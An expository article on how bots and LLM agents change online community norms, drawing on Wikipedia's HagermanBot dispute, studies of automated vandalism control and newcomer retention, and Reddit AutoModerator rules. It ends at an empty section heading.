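# How automated participants change the norms of the online communities they join

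## Community norms, automated members, and how a change in norms is measured

An online community is a group of people who meet regularly on a shared site, such as the editors of Wikipedia, the viewers of a Twitch channel or the members of a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit). Most also contain programs that delete posts, welcome newcomers, repair vandalised articles or chat. An automated participant is any program that acts in a community through an account or a moderation role. Until a few years ago, nearly all of them were bots, which follow fixed rules or narrow statistical models. The newer LLM agents run on large language models, write their own text and choose some of their own actions. Either kind could change what a group treats as acceptable, whether or not anyone intended it to.

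### Norms, conventions and written rules

A norm is a group's shared expectation of how its members should behave, backed by approval or disapproval. For example, members of a bicycle repair forum might expect anyone asking for help to say what they have already tried. People who do this get patient answers, while someone who writes only "my gears slip, help" gets a few downvotes and a curt "what have you tried?"

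Two beliefs sustain this practice. Members believe that most people who ask questions describe their attempts (the descriptive norm), and that other members approve of this and think less of people who don't (the injunctive norm). In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished the two and used littering to show why the distinction matters. They left handbills on the windscreens of 139 visitors returning to a hospital parking garage. When the researchers had covered the floor with litter, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill on it, compared with 11% when the floor had been swept clean. If a stranger had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitors, drawing their attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout. The conditions differed in the evidence about what other people do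 and in whether visitors' attention was drawn to it. A program that changes what members see each other doing might therefore change behaviour without changing what they disapprove of.

Norms can differ from private opinions because they depend on people's beliefs about others, and those beliefs can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would.

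A written rule is just a text, such as "State what you have tried" in the forum's sidebar. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 Reddit communities. But the bicycle forum could have the rule and ignore it, or have the norm for years before anyone wrote it down. Moderators (members, usually volunteers, who can remove posts and exclude people) sometimes enforce a habit quietly for a long time before they make it a rule. Posting the rule can even work against the norm. *Regulation and Compliance*, a set of course notes on online communities, warns that prominent guidelines may suggest that people often break them.

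The forum also has conventions, which are shared ways of doing something that people follow because others do. For example, members add "fixed" to a thread's title once the bicycle works. "Solved" would work equally well and offend nobody, but members write "fixed" because everyone else does.

### How newcomers learn what a group expects

Newcomers learn a community's norms by watching other members, being corrected and reading the rules (Gürkan and Suchow, *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities*, 2022). *Understanding Newcomer Persistence in Social VR* (2026) reports that new users of the virtual-reality platform VRChat hung back and imitated experienced ones, and that some asked questions. They also watched how others reacted to a third person's behaviour, noting whether they laughed, got irritated or went quiet. Newcomers thus learn a good deal from corrections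 aimed at others, so a bot that publicly warns one member may also be teaching everyone who sees the warning.

Newcomers also influence the group. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) models each Reddit user's comments as a mixture of the local vocabulary and the vocabularies of communities where that user had posted before. Across 112 subreddits, this mixture predicted unseen comments modestly better than a model in which everyone fully adopts the local language, and far better than one in which no one does. So newcomers mostly adopt the community's language but also change it a little. Vocabulary is a loose stand-in for norms, and the study did not single out bots. Still, if human newcomers can change a group, there is no obvious reason why automated ones could not.

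Gürkan and Suchow also found that, in a subreddit whose members rate faces on a strictly policed scale, people whose judgments already fitted the scale when they arrived became more involved. So some of what looks like members learning a community's norms comes from people who already agreed with those norms choosing to stay.

### Kinds of automated participant

The kinds of automated members differ in what they can do and who controls them. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the program and is responsible for it, has primary control.

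| Kind | What it can do | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation bot | Removes posts, sends warnings and flags cases for review | Usually the community's moderators, within the options that a platform or developer offers |
| Utility bot | Does chores, such as undoing damaging edits or linking reference articles | Its developer, who may be a member or an outsider |
| Social chatbot | Greets people, jokes, runs games and answers in group chat | A developer writes it; moderators or a channel's owner switch features on and off |
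| Disclosed LLM agent | Writes open-ended replies and may hold other powers that the community grants | A known operator, sometimes together with the members |
| Undisclosed LLM agent | Writes the same sort of text while passing for a person | An operator whom the community cannot identify |

Reddit's AutoModerator, which acts on posts that match conditions written by moderators, belongs in the first row. HagermanBot, which signed comments that Wikipedia editors had left unsigned, belongs in the second.

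*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) notes that communities often rely on bots built by outsiders, who offer few settings, know little of local customs and typically leave once the bot runs. When a member builds the bot, the few people who can code gain a say that others lack. LLMs lower that barrier, because anyone can write instructions in plain language. The paper's system let members of six Discord servers (chat communities) propose, test and vote on the behaviour of an LLM bot. The trial showed that shared control is workable, but it ran for only five days, so it provides little evidence about whether such control lasts.

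Research on programs as members of a group, rather than as one person's assistant, is fairly recent. *Beyond Dyadic Interactions* (Seering, Luria and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 104 papers on chatbots and found that 91 dealt with programs that talk to one user at a time and only 6 with programs that take part in group conversation. It suggested that chatbots might teach newcomers norms by modelling good behaviour. The paper predates LLM agents, and this suggestion was mostly a design idea at the time.

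The last two rows of the table differ only in disclosure, which means telling members that an account is automated and who operates it. Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has put an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The label shows that an account is automated but not who operates it. Many operators would not want to disclose either fact. *AgentRob* (2026), for example, cites an analysis of "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to produce human-sounding posts.

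### Routes from a program to a norm

An automated participant could shift a norm by any of the following routes, which the bicycle forum can illustrate.

- It enforces the norm. A bot holds back every question that lacks the word "tried". Newcomers learn what gets through, which may be the word and not the effort.
- It states or rewards the norm, for instance by replying to each new question with the rule, or by thanking people who described their attempts. This should affect the injunctive norm, provided members take the bot's approval to stand for the group's.
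- It takes over the work of upholding the norm. Once a bot asks "what have you tried?" within seconds, regulars may stop asking, and newcomers no longer see any person who minds.
- It sets an example that people copy. Tsvetkova and Yasseri, in *Human-Machine Social Systems*, report that Reddit users' replies to joke bots imitate the bots' words and mood, even though the bots are plainly automated.
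- It adds numbers. Thirty agents posting bare questions would make bare questions look normal, which is a direct push on the descriptive norm.
- It poses as human, and so borrows the weight that members give to a fellow cyclist. If they find out, they may start to doubt one another.
- It provokes new rules. A forum that never had to decide whether advice must come from someone who has held a spanner may have to decide once agents begin answering.

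The routes overlap. A hidden network of agents sets an example, increases the number of participants and poses as human all at once, so when a study finds that the network had an effect, it is hard to tell which of these caused it.

### Why a change in behaviour is not yet a change in norm

Suppose the forum's moderators install a bot that posts a reminder of the rule, and more newcomers start to describe what they tried. This doesn't necessarily mean the norm has changed. People may follow the rule only because the bot reminds them, and stop when the bot fails. If the bot instead removes posts that break the rule, the share of good questions on display rises even if nobody writes differently. The share may also rise because careless askers have left the forum.

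Philosophers of norms have long recognized that behavior alone doesn't show whether a norm exists. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, so this is a habit rather than a norm. A norm can also exist when nobody is seen following it. Among the Ik, a people the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, starving hunters hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share. An observer would have seen no sharing, even though the hunters went alone because of the norm of sharing. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) raise the same problem for simulated societies of LLM agents, where steady cooperation may reflect shared expectations, strategy or imitation.

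To show that a norm has changed, a researcher needs to measure expectations and sanctions as well as behaviour. On the bicycle forum, the researcher would ask members how many of the next ten newcomers will say what they tried, and how many regulars would disapprove of one who didn't. The researcher would also check whether people still downvote or correct questions that leave this out, preferably with the bot switched off.

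In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested in the laboratory whether labelling a group member as an AI changes the group's norms. Groups of three people and one simple program played ten rounds of a game in which each player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Afterwards participants rated how socially appropriate various contributions were, and stated what they believed others gave and what they believed others thought one should give. Among 236 participants, the label had no detectable effect on behaviour or on any of these beliefs, and the data ruled out an effect on contributions as large as 5 tokens. But players saw only the group's total, so they could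 not single out the program's conduct as forum members can when each post carries a name.

*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which perceived norms and behaviour changed together. Participants discussed charity with five chatbots, which mixed scripted lines with LLM-written replies. Only some participants were given chatbots whose profiles resembled their own in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. This group scored higher than the others on both the descriptive norm (6.21 against 5.31) and the injunctive norm (6.50 against 5.35). Their average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, while the other group's rose from $0.16 to $0.38. The study measured the right things, but its sample was very small (29 participants) and it had no comparison group without chatbots. It is therefore better evidence of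 which chatbots have more influence than of how much influence chatbots have overall.

Questionnaires are hard to run in a live forum, so researchers usually infer norms from the traces members leave. In *Social Norms and the Dynamics of Online Incivility*, Shmargad, Coe and colleagues (2021) analysed over 6,000 newspaper comments, using incivility in nearby comments to measure the descriptive norm and up votes to measure the injunctive one. People were more likely to be uncivil again when their first uncivil comment had appeared near others and received up votes. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) had three coders compare high- and low-scoring replies in five subreddits and infer the unwritten norms from the differences. These proxies are sensible but imperfect, because a member may up vote a comment for fitting the community's norms, for expressing a view they share, or for making them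 laugh.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Even a perfect measure of norms would not show what caused a change. Comparing a community before and after it adopts a bot can mislead, because communities do not adopt bots at random moments. *Who Uses Bots?* (2020) found strong evidence that larger communities make more use of custom moderation bots. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *How Online Communities Adapt to New Platforms with Public APIs*, moderators of large Discord communities turned to bots because the built-in tools could not cope with tens of thousands of members. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, a study of 156 subreddits, likewise traces the spread of moderation bots to the limits of volunteer labour. Bots therefore tend to arrive when a community is growing or in trouble, and growth and trouble also change norms by themselves,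 which confounds the comparison.

A partial remedy is to find a similar community without a bot. Say the bicycle forum installs its reminder bot in March. In February 60% of newcomers' questions followed the rule, and in April 66% do. A motorcycle forum with the same rule and no bot goes from 60% to 62% over the same months. Something other than the bot, perhaps the season, seems to have been worth 2 points, and the estimate subtracts it:

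(66 − 60) − (62 − 60) = 4 percentage points.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the bot, rule-following in the bicycle forum would also have risen by 2 points. Nobody can observe this directly, because the bicycle forum had the bot in April. If researchers find that rule-following changed similarly in both forums during the months before March, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

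The moderators' reason for installing the bot can easily make the assumption false. If they installed it because a popular video was sending them crowds of beginners, rule-following might have fallen to 57% without it. The bot's effect would then be 9 points, and the estimate of 4 would be too low. If they installed it after one unusually bad month and rewrote the sidebar the same week, rule-following might have recovered to 65% without the bot, and the bot's effect would be only 1 point. Either could happen even though both forums started at 60%.

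A field experiment, which randomly assigns a treatment to people in their ordinary setting, would avoid the problem because chance decides who meets the bot. Such experiments are difficult to run for automated moderation. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) explain that leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up posts that may harm others, and that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. Reminders and thank-you messages are easier to randomise, because withholding a thank-you does not leave harmful content up.

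## How Wikipedia's bots turned loose customs into strict rules

Wikipedia's software saves nearly every edit, including those on the pages where editors argue about rules. In "The Lives of Bots", a chapter of the Institute of Network Cultures' *Critical Point of View* (2011), the ethnographer R. Stuart Geiger used these records to reconstruct the short, quarrelsome history of HagermanBot, a simple rule-based bot from 2006. Wikipedia's early bots were not assigned at random, however, so the site offers no clean experiment on automated enforcement.

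### A custom with patchy enforcement

Wikipedia's editors discuss articles on talk pages, which they edit the same way they edit articles. The software doesn't add a commenter's name automatically, so editors are supposed to end each comment with four tildes, which the software turns into a linked username and a time. If they don't, readers have to search the page's history to find out who wrote a comment and when.

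In 2006 a written guideline asked editors to sign their comments, and a few volunteers added missing signatures by hand. On the morning of 17 October, for example, the editor ZeroOne added a notice naming the author to a comment that had been unsigned for about 25 minutes. Two hours later ZeroOne spent twenty minutes doing the same for eight more. Other comments stayed unsigned for days or weeks, or were never signed at all.

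ZeroOne suggested that a bot could do this work, but the discussion petered out after about a dozen comments. Another editor, Hagerman, then wrote one, possibly without knowing of the suggestion, and on 1 December applied to the Bot Approvals Group, the committee of volunteers that decides which bots may run. One member, Tawker, asked for a demonstration and a technical detail, and approved the bot about 24 hours later. No other editor took part. (Tawker had some sympathy for bots. A few weeks earlier he had entered his own anti-vandalism program as a candidate for Wikipedia's highest disputes committee.)

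HagermanBot started work just after midnight on 3 December 2006. It signed 790 comments on the first day and made slightly over 5,000 edits in the next five days. It made more edits that month than any human editor.

### The objections and the opt-out settlement

Some complaints about HagermanBot concerned programming errors, which Hagerman fixed, but others were about what it was designed to do. Editors who liked to save a comment and sign it a moment later found that the bot had already signed it for them, and one called its notice embarrassing because it made them look like rule-breakers. Some did not want a program editing messages on their personal talk pages. The editor Sensemaker usually signed by typing just "-Sensemaker". The bot recognised only the standard signature, so it labelled these comments unsigned about a dozen times in the first few days. Sensemaker usually deleted the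 label.

Sensemaker asked how to stop HagermanBot from signing their comments. Hagerman agreed to an exemption within ten minutes and changed the code 15 minutes later. He reversed the decision after another editor pointed out that a typed name doesn't show when a comment was posted, which readers need to know to follow a discussion. Sensemaker protested in an unsigned comment, which HagermanBot then signed.

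The dispute then moved to the Bot Approvals Group, where the two sides argued over who had the burden of proof. The bot's supporters said that the guideline already called for signatures, so anyone who disliked the bot should get the guideline changed. Its critics replied that people could agree comments should be signed without agreeing that a program should correct everyone who didn't sign. They thought Hagerman needed consensus for the bot itself. Both sides could cite the guideline, which asked for a signature on every comment but also said that nobody should be punished for leaving one out.

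On 6 December the editor Rich Farmbrough proposed, as a compromise, a list where editors could enter their names if they wanted the bot to leave them alone. Farmbrough thought Hagerman was reading the guideline correctly, but that bots ought to behave better than people. Hagerman agreed to the list the next day. Some critics had wanted the bot to sign only for people who asked it to, but they did not get this. In practice the list protected the bot. When new objectors asked who had given Hagerman the right to do this, Hagerman pointed to the approval and invited them to opt out. Because opting out was so easy, they had little reason to keep objecting.

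The arrangement spread quickly. By 18 December, Farmbrough, Hagerman and a member of the approvals group had designed a tag, "nobots", that editors could place on a page to turn bots away. The tag worked only on bots programmed to check for it. One developer wrote a 75-line function to do this, others cut it to four lines and translated it into five programming languages, and the standard kits for writing bots eventually included it by default. The approvals group began to reject some applications that offered no opt-out. The application form still included a question about the tag in 2020, which the applicant for *DeltaQuadBot 8* (2020) answered "No". HagermanBot thus led to a new norm on Wikipedia for how people who run bots should treat people who object to the bots.

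### What changes when enforcement is certain and immediate

Editors who had put up with ZeroOne objected to HagermanBot, although both attached the same notice under the same guideline. The bot's consistency and speed help explain why. Suppose volunteers repaired one unsigned comment in ten. An editor who left twelve comments unsigned would receive about one correction, perhaps days later, and could reasonably treat signing as an optional courtesy. The bot would correct all twelve, each within moments, which would make signing compulsory in practice, whatever the guideline says about punishment.

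A notice that arrives a week later looks like tidying up, but one that arrives immediately leaves no time to fix the omission oneself and looks like a reprimand. The bot also narrowed what counted as compliance. A human reader knows who wrote a comment ending in "-Sensemaker", but the program needed a standard pattern, so a loose expectation that people identify themselves became a requirement to do so in one particular way.

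Geiger emphasizes disagreement among editors. Two groups had interpreted a vague guideline differently for some time, but hadn't noticed because enforcement was patchy. Universal enforcement made one interpretation binding on everyone, which suddenly made the other group visible.

This is a persuasive account of one dispute, but Geiger followed the argument and did not count signatures. The records show that sanctions changed and that members noticed and resented it. They don't establish whether more editors began to sign voluntarily or to expect it of each other. The case also attracted attention because people fought over it, and many bots have enforced small rules on Wikipedia without anyone minding.

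### Speed bump or radar gun

Geiger borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A neighbourhood can slow drivers down with a police officer or a speed bump. Unlike an officer, the bump jolts a reckless teenager and an ambulance on call alike. But engineers and officials put it there, and residents may find the public works department easier to persuade than the police. Similarly, nobody could reason with HagermanBot itself, but Sensemaker persuaded Hagerman to change its code, at first in under half an hour.

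The rival view, which Geiger attributes to Besiki Stvilia and colleagues, is that bots are one of the tools editors use to keep articles consistent, along with templates and written standards. In this view, experienced editors enforce the norms and use bots to do it faster, as a police officer uses a car and a radar gun. Bots were easy to treat as a detail in 2005 and 2006, when they made only a few per cent of edits. In *The Social Roles of Bots and Assisted Editing Programs*, Geiger counted 12.35 million edits between early February and the start of April 2009. Bots had made 16.3% of them, and people using assisted editing programs another 12.2%. The increase does not refute the tool view, because editors could still be the ones enforcing the norms, with bots letting them do more of it.

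The tool view is right about responsibility, since Hagerman chose the rule, wrote the code and answered the complaints. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (Tran, 2024), individual users still run most of Wikipedia's moderation tools outside the site's own software. The tool view explains the bot's effects less well. If HagermanBot had merely helped Hagerman do more of what ZeroOne did, people who tolerated ZeroOne's work should have tolerated the bot's. A tireless human who corrected every comment within seconds might have caused the same row, but then the cause would be speed and coverage, which in practice only software supplies.

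### How Wikipedia decides which bots may run

English Wikipedia's rules for bots grew out of problems with a program called rambot. Torsten Kleinz's *My Colleague the Robot* (2017) recounts how, from October 2002, rambot used US government data to create over 30,000 short articles about towns, at a time when the encyclopedia had only about 50,000 articles. Errors in the data spoiled more than 2,000 of them, and the new pages overwhelmed the list editors used to watch for recent changes. The community considered giving up bots altogether, but decided to allow those that met strict conditions.

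Under Wikipedia's bot policy as it stood in May 2024, a bot's operator files a public application, describing exactly what the bot will do and linking to discussions that show the community wants it done. Other editors comment, and a member of the approvals group usually authorises a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any damage. The group then approves or declines the task. Approval covers only that task, so a new one usually needs a new application.

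The bot must have a separate account, with a name that makes clear it is automated and a page that identifies its operator. The operator is responsible for whatever the bot does and must answer questions promptly and politely. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval. The policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, because they produce too many false positives (acceptable text that the program treats as a mistake). Bots that undo vandalism are exempt if the community has accepted their rate of false positives.

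This system is quite demanding, and it includes much of what people now ask of AI agents, such as disclosure, a known operator and an off switch. Its weak point is deciding who counts as the community. One person approved HagermanBot in one day. The policy now warns that agreement among a few people on a quiet page has often led to controversy once others hear of it. The approvals group has faced the same complaint about its membership. *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, reports that in May 2007 an editor proposed abolishing the group as a self-enforcing bureaucracy. The group survived and tried open membership, but that trial ended in February 2008 after a self-nominated member rushed through a bot that did not follow the rules. The system also assumes that operators can describe a program's tasks in advance. That limitation mattered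 less before 2026, when English Wikipedia adopted rules on language models and had to deal with the agent TomWikiAssist.

### Do the bots fight one another?

A well-known study, *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016), seemed to show that this oversight had failed. It examined 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. Over the ten years, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times, while each human reverted other humans an average of 3 times. The researchers took systematic reverting as a sign of conflict and blamed a lack of coordination among the bots' owners. They also noted that bots make far more edits than people, and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts. Most of the clashes involved links between language editions,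 and the researchers believed that these clashes had ended in 2013, when Wikipedia began to store such links centrally.

Geiger and Halfaker's reply, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), objected to counting every revert as a fight. Their best example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots in March 2013. It was removing language links that a new central store had made redundant, and it had approval to do so. In other cases, one editor renamed an article, another changed the title back months later, and a different bot updated the pages that pointed to the article each time. The second bot's edit restored the earlier text, so it counted as a revert, although both bots were doing the same task.

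Geiger and Halfaker collected reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They sorted them by the explanatory notes that bots leave with their edits and checked samples by hand. In about 94% of the 561,936 reverts in articles, the reverted bot did not revert back. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that at most 4% reflected real conflict, and probably about 0.5%. In one of the real conflicts, two bots programmed to write a link differently undid each other's edits 41 times between 2010 and 2012 before anyone noticed. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a student project by Newcomb and Mangane, reached a similar conclusion about four bots in January 2019, finding malfunctions and routine work but no conflict between bots. Geiger and Halfaker make the stronger case because they looked at what the bots were doing. The more serious harm may have come from programs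 that worked as their developers intended.

### What automated vandalism control did to newcomers

Someone making a first edit usually doesn't know, as Sensemaker did, how to find a bot's operator or which committee to petition. From 2006, Wikipedia's editors built programs to deal with growing vandalism. Some were bots that reverted edits on their own. By 2012 the busiest, a machine-learning bot called ClueBot NG, was rejecting more than 40,000 edits a month, typically within five seconds. Other programs, such as Huggle, showed suspicious edits to a human, who could reject them with a single click.

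In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether these programs were driving away people Wikipedia needed. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia had peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then begun to fall, largely because fewer newcomers stayed. One possible explanation, which would not fault the programs, was that newcomers had become worse and the site was right to turn them away.

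To test this, the researchers sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers judged each newcomer's first session of edits without seeing its date. They graded newcomers as vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who meant well but did poor work, or people who made valuable contributions. The raters agreed less than expected on these four grades, so the researchers only separated the two better grades, the "desirable newcomers", from the two worse ones. With two categories, 93.6% of ratings matched the group's.

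The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006. It then stayed fairly steady, while the experience of desirable newcomers changed a great deal.

| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing two to six months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

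Taken at face value, a regression on 1,708 desirable newcomers links a revert in the first session to about 40% lower odds of staying. If the revert was made with an automated or semi-automated tool, the odds were lower by a further 88% or so. This second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of about 3% to one of about 99%. A sample of 100,000 newcomers gave a more precise estimate, roughly a further halving of the odds, but that sample included vandals.

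The study also shows how newcomers lost a chance to learn the site's norms. Wikipedia's customary advice is to edit boldly and, if someone reverts the edit, to discuss it with them. Halfaker and colleagues checked whether, when newcomers followed this advice, the person who had reverted them wrote on the same talk page within a week. In 2010, 56% of experienced editors who had reverted by hand did so, compared with 53% of users of Twinkle, a tool that adds shortcuts to the ordinary web page, and 7% of Huggle users. The major bots never replied, because nobody had programmed them to, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with one. The figure for Twinkle suggests that the problem is less with software in general than with software built to get through a queue as fast as possible. People who choose Huggle may also be less inclined to talk.

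People using semi-automated tools made most of the tool-based reverts of newcomers, and fully automatic bots made fewer. The researchers suggest that this was partly because early controversies over bots had taught bot developers to be careful with registered editors. If so, the norm of politeness that came out of disputes like HagermanBot's applied to bots but mostly not to semi-automated tools, which may have felt much the same to a newcomer.

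### How far the causal claim holds

The study's data support a weaker claim than its subtitle, which says that Wikipedia's reaction to its popularity "is causing its decline". Reverts weren't random. Even among desirable newcomers, those who were reverted had probably made clumsier edits, so they might have left anyway. Other things changed around the same time. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors in 2006 to put quality before quantity, and the community tightened its rules on biographies after a libel scandal.

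The figures in the table also limit how much first-session reverts can explain. Suppose that no newcomer who suffered one ever came back. Then everyone who stayed in early 2006 belonged to the 93.9% who had escaped reverts, and 27.3% of that group stayed (25.6 ÷ 0.939). A year later 81.8% escaped. If they had stayed at the same rate, the share of all desirable newcomers who stayed would have been

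0.818 × 27.3% ≈ 22.3%.

The actual figure was 11.7%, so even on this extreme assumption, the increase in reverts explains only 3.3 percentage points of the 13.9-point fall. Deleted articles, reverts after the first session and a less friendly atmosphere may explain some of the rest. The regression also showed that newcomers became less likely to stay over the years for reasons other than rejection. The case against the tools is weaker still, because their share of the reverts of desirable newcomers was zero at the start of 2006 and reached 40% only in 2010, long after the sharpest fall in retention.

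Some later accounts drop these doubts. *ORES* (2019), a paper on a machine-learning system for Wikipedia, says that the shift to impersonal treatment of newcomers caused the decline. The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) describes a replication on 769 wikis hosted by the company Wikia. The average wiki grew, levelled off and shrank much as Wikipedia had. Newcomers to these wikis also met more reverts and stayed for less time, and *Is English Wikipedia's 'rise and decline' typical?* (2018), another account of the replication, adds that the two trends were related. This makes the link between rejection and leaving more credible, but it also makes Wikipedia's bots look less essential to the decline, since hundreds of smaller wikis are unlikely to have had vandalism control on a similar scale. German Wikipedia does not let bots revert people on their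 own, and Kleinz reports that it has also struggled to keep editors, though its editors do use Huggle.

*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) reviews attempts to retain newcomers through friendlier, less impersonal treatment, which have had mixed results. In a randomised trial on German Wikipedia, 42% of the newcomers who received an award with no material value were active the next month, compared with 35% of those who did not. A new home page for beginners, tested on 244,060 newcomers in 27 language editions, had no effect on retention. A randomised trial of the Teahouse, a help forum staffed by volunteers, found that it improved retention, although *The Signpost* (2024) reports that outside researchers suspect this result was due to chance. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* randomly varied the warnings that newcomers received after a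 revert, and found that the most effective wording depended on why the newcomer had joined.

Zhou and colleagues studied 34,073 newcomers who asked a volunteer mentor a question on English Wikipedia between 2021 and 2026. About a quarter never got an answer. By comparing otherwise similar newcomers, the researchers estimate that a reply raised the share who edited an article in the next two weeks from 20% to 22%. The gain was 3.4 percentage points for questions about rules and norms, as one would expect if newcomers need a person to explain what the community expects. However, the comparison was not randomised, and the overall effect shrinks by about half when the two weeks start at the same time for both groups.

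## How Reddit's AutoModerator turns norms into text patterns

HagermanBot recognised only one way of signing a comment because its developer gave it only one pattern to look for. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write such patterns themselves to catch insults, spam, off-topic questions and badly formatted titles. Their main tool is AutoModerator, a rule-based bot that Reddit built into the whole site in 2015. Moderators and their programs removed 22% of all submissions between March and October 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). For a more recent period, Reddit reported that moderators had removed over 81 million posts and comments, 68.6% of them through automated systems such as AutoModerator.

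### How a rule works

AutoModerator checks new posts and comments against a community's rules, each of which consists of conditions and actions. The conditions can concern the words or character patterns in a post, the number of users who have reported it, or the age and karma of the author's account (karma is a running score based on other users' votes). When all of a rule's conditions hold, the program acts, for example by removing the post, holding it for a moderator, or posting a comment underneath it.

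Suppose the bicycle forum is a subreddit whose members expect one another to be patient with beginners. Visitors keep turning up and calling people idiots, so a moderator writes this rule:

```
type: comment
body (includes-word): ["idiot", "moron"]
author:
    account_age: "< 30 days"
action: filter
action_reason: "Possible insult from a new account"
```

The rule applies to comments that contain either word and come from accounts less than 30 days old. The "filter" action removes the comment from public view and puts it in the moderation queue, a page where moderators see what users have reported and programs have flagged. The last line is a note to the moderators.

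A visitor whose account is nine days old writes, "Only an idiot puts oil on a brake disc." The program removes this because it is a comment, contains "idiot", and comes from an account less than 30 days old. It would have left the same comment up if the account had been 31 days old. That evening a moderator opens the queue, agrees that the comment was an insult, and confirms the removal.

The moderator's rule checks only for two words and the age of an account. It doesn't describe the norm of being patient with beginners, which depends on tone, timing and how often someone has already asked. The rule works only to the extent that those words and account ages tend to coincide with impatience.

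### What a pattern leaves out

The next day a beginner with a new account writes, "I felt like an idiot when I saw I'd put the wheel in backwards." The comment meets all the conditions, so AutoModerator removes it too. It also removes a comment from a newcomer who is only reporting that someone at their cycling club called them a moron. A long-standing member then writes, "Well done, genius, maybe read the manual next time." The norm forbids this kind of contempt, but the comment stays up because it contains neither word and comes from an old account.

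People who judge such cases look beyond the text. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators who together ran 408 subreddits. Over 84% said they at least sometimes leave the queue to find more context before deciding. They read the surrounding conversation, or look up the author's history to see whether a borderline comment was a joke or the latest of many provocations. One moderator considered how the author had behaved in other subreddits, while another refused to punish anyone for conduct elsewhere. A text pattern doesn't take any of this history into account, so using one settles that disagreement without discussion.

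Matching on spelling can catch harmless comments and miss insults. If a moderator tells AutoModerator to look for "ass" anywhere in the text, and not just as a whole word, it will catch every comment that mentions a cassette, the set of sprockets on a bicycle's rear wheel. Someone who notices that "idiot" never gets through can write "1d10t" instead. The moderator can then write a pattern that accepts a 1 for an "i" and a 0 for an "o", which works until someone puts full stops between the letters. According to a research review on HackerNoon, AutoModerator needs continuous updates because users keep changing their behaviour and language.

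Still, word patterns capture a surprising amount of what moderators do. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues used subreddits' past removals to build tables of words and phrases, scored by how strongly each was associated with removal. These tables performed about as well as neural networks trained for the same task. This gives some support to AutoModerator's use of word patterns, though if the past removals included AutoModerator's own, the agreement is partly circular. The result also doesn't show whether moderators were right to remove those comments.

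### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if a filter wrongly flags only a small share of acceptable comments, most of the comments it flags may be acceptable. Suppose a subreddit receives 10,000 comments, 200 of which break a rule. If the filter catches 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800, it flags 160 comments that break a rule and 294 that don't.

| | Comments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
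| Break the rule | 200 | 160 |
| Acceptable | 9,800 | 294 |
| Total | 10,000 | 454 |

Only 160 of the 454 flagged comments, or 35%, are real violations. The other 294 are false positives, and 40 violations go unflagged. Acceptable comments outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false positives than correct flags.

The proportion of correct flags depends heavily on how common violations are, which statisticians call the base rate. If 10% of comments broke the rule, about 75% of the same filter's flags would be correct. If 0.5% did, about 12% would be. So when moderators write a rule during a wave of trolling, a smaller share of its flags will be correct once the trolls leave, even though its wording hasn't changed.

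The harm from false positives depends on the action the moderators chose. If the rule holds comments for review, someone has to read 454 of them to find 160 violations while the other 294 wait. That is tedious, but much less so than reading 10,000. If the rule removes comments, the 294 acceptable ones stay removed unless somebody notices. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan point out that moderators can review filtered comments systematically only in the queue, and the moderators they surveyed used it in very different ways. Some checked the filtered items first to restore wrongly caught posts quickly. Others thought reports from human users should come first. Four didn't use the queue at all, and one of these helped run two subreddits with millions of members, relying mostly on AutoModerator and custom AI systems.

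### Errors, secrecy and extra work

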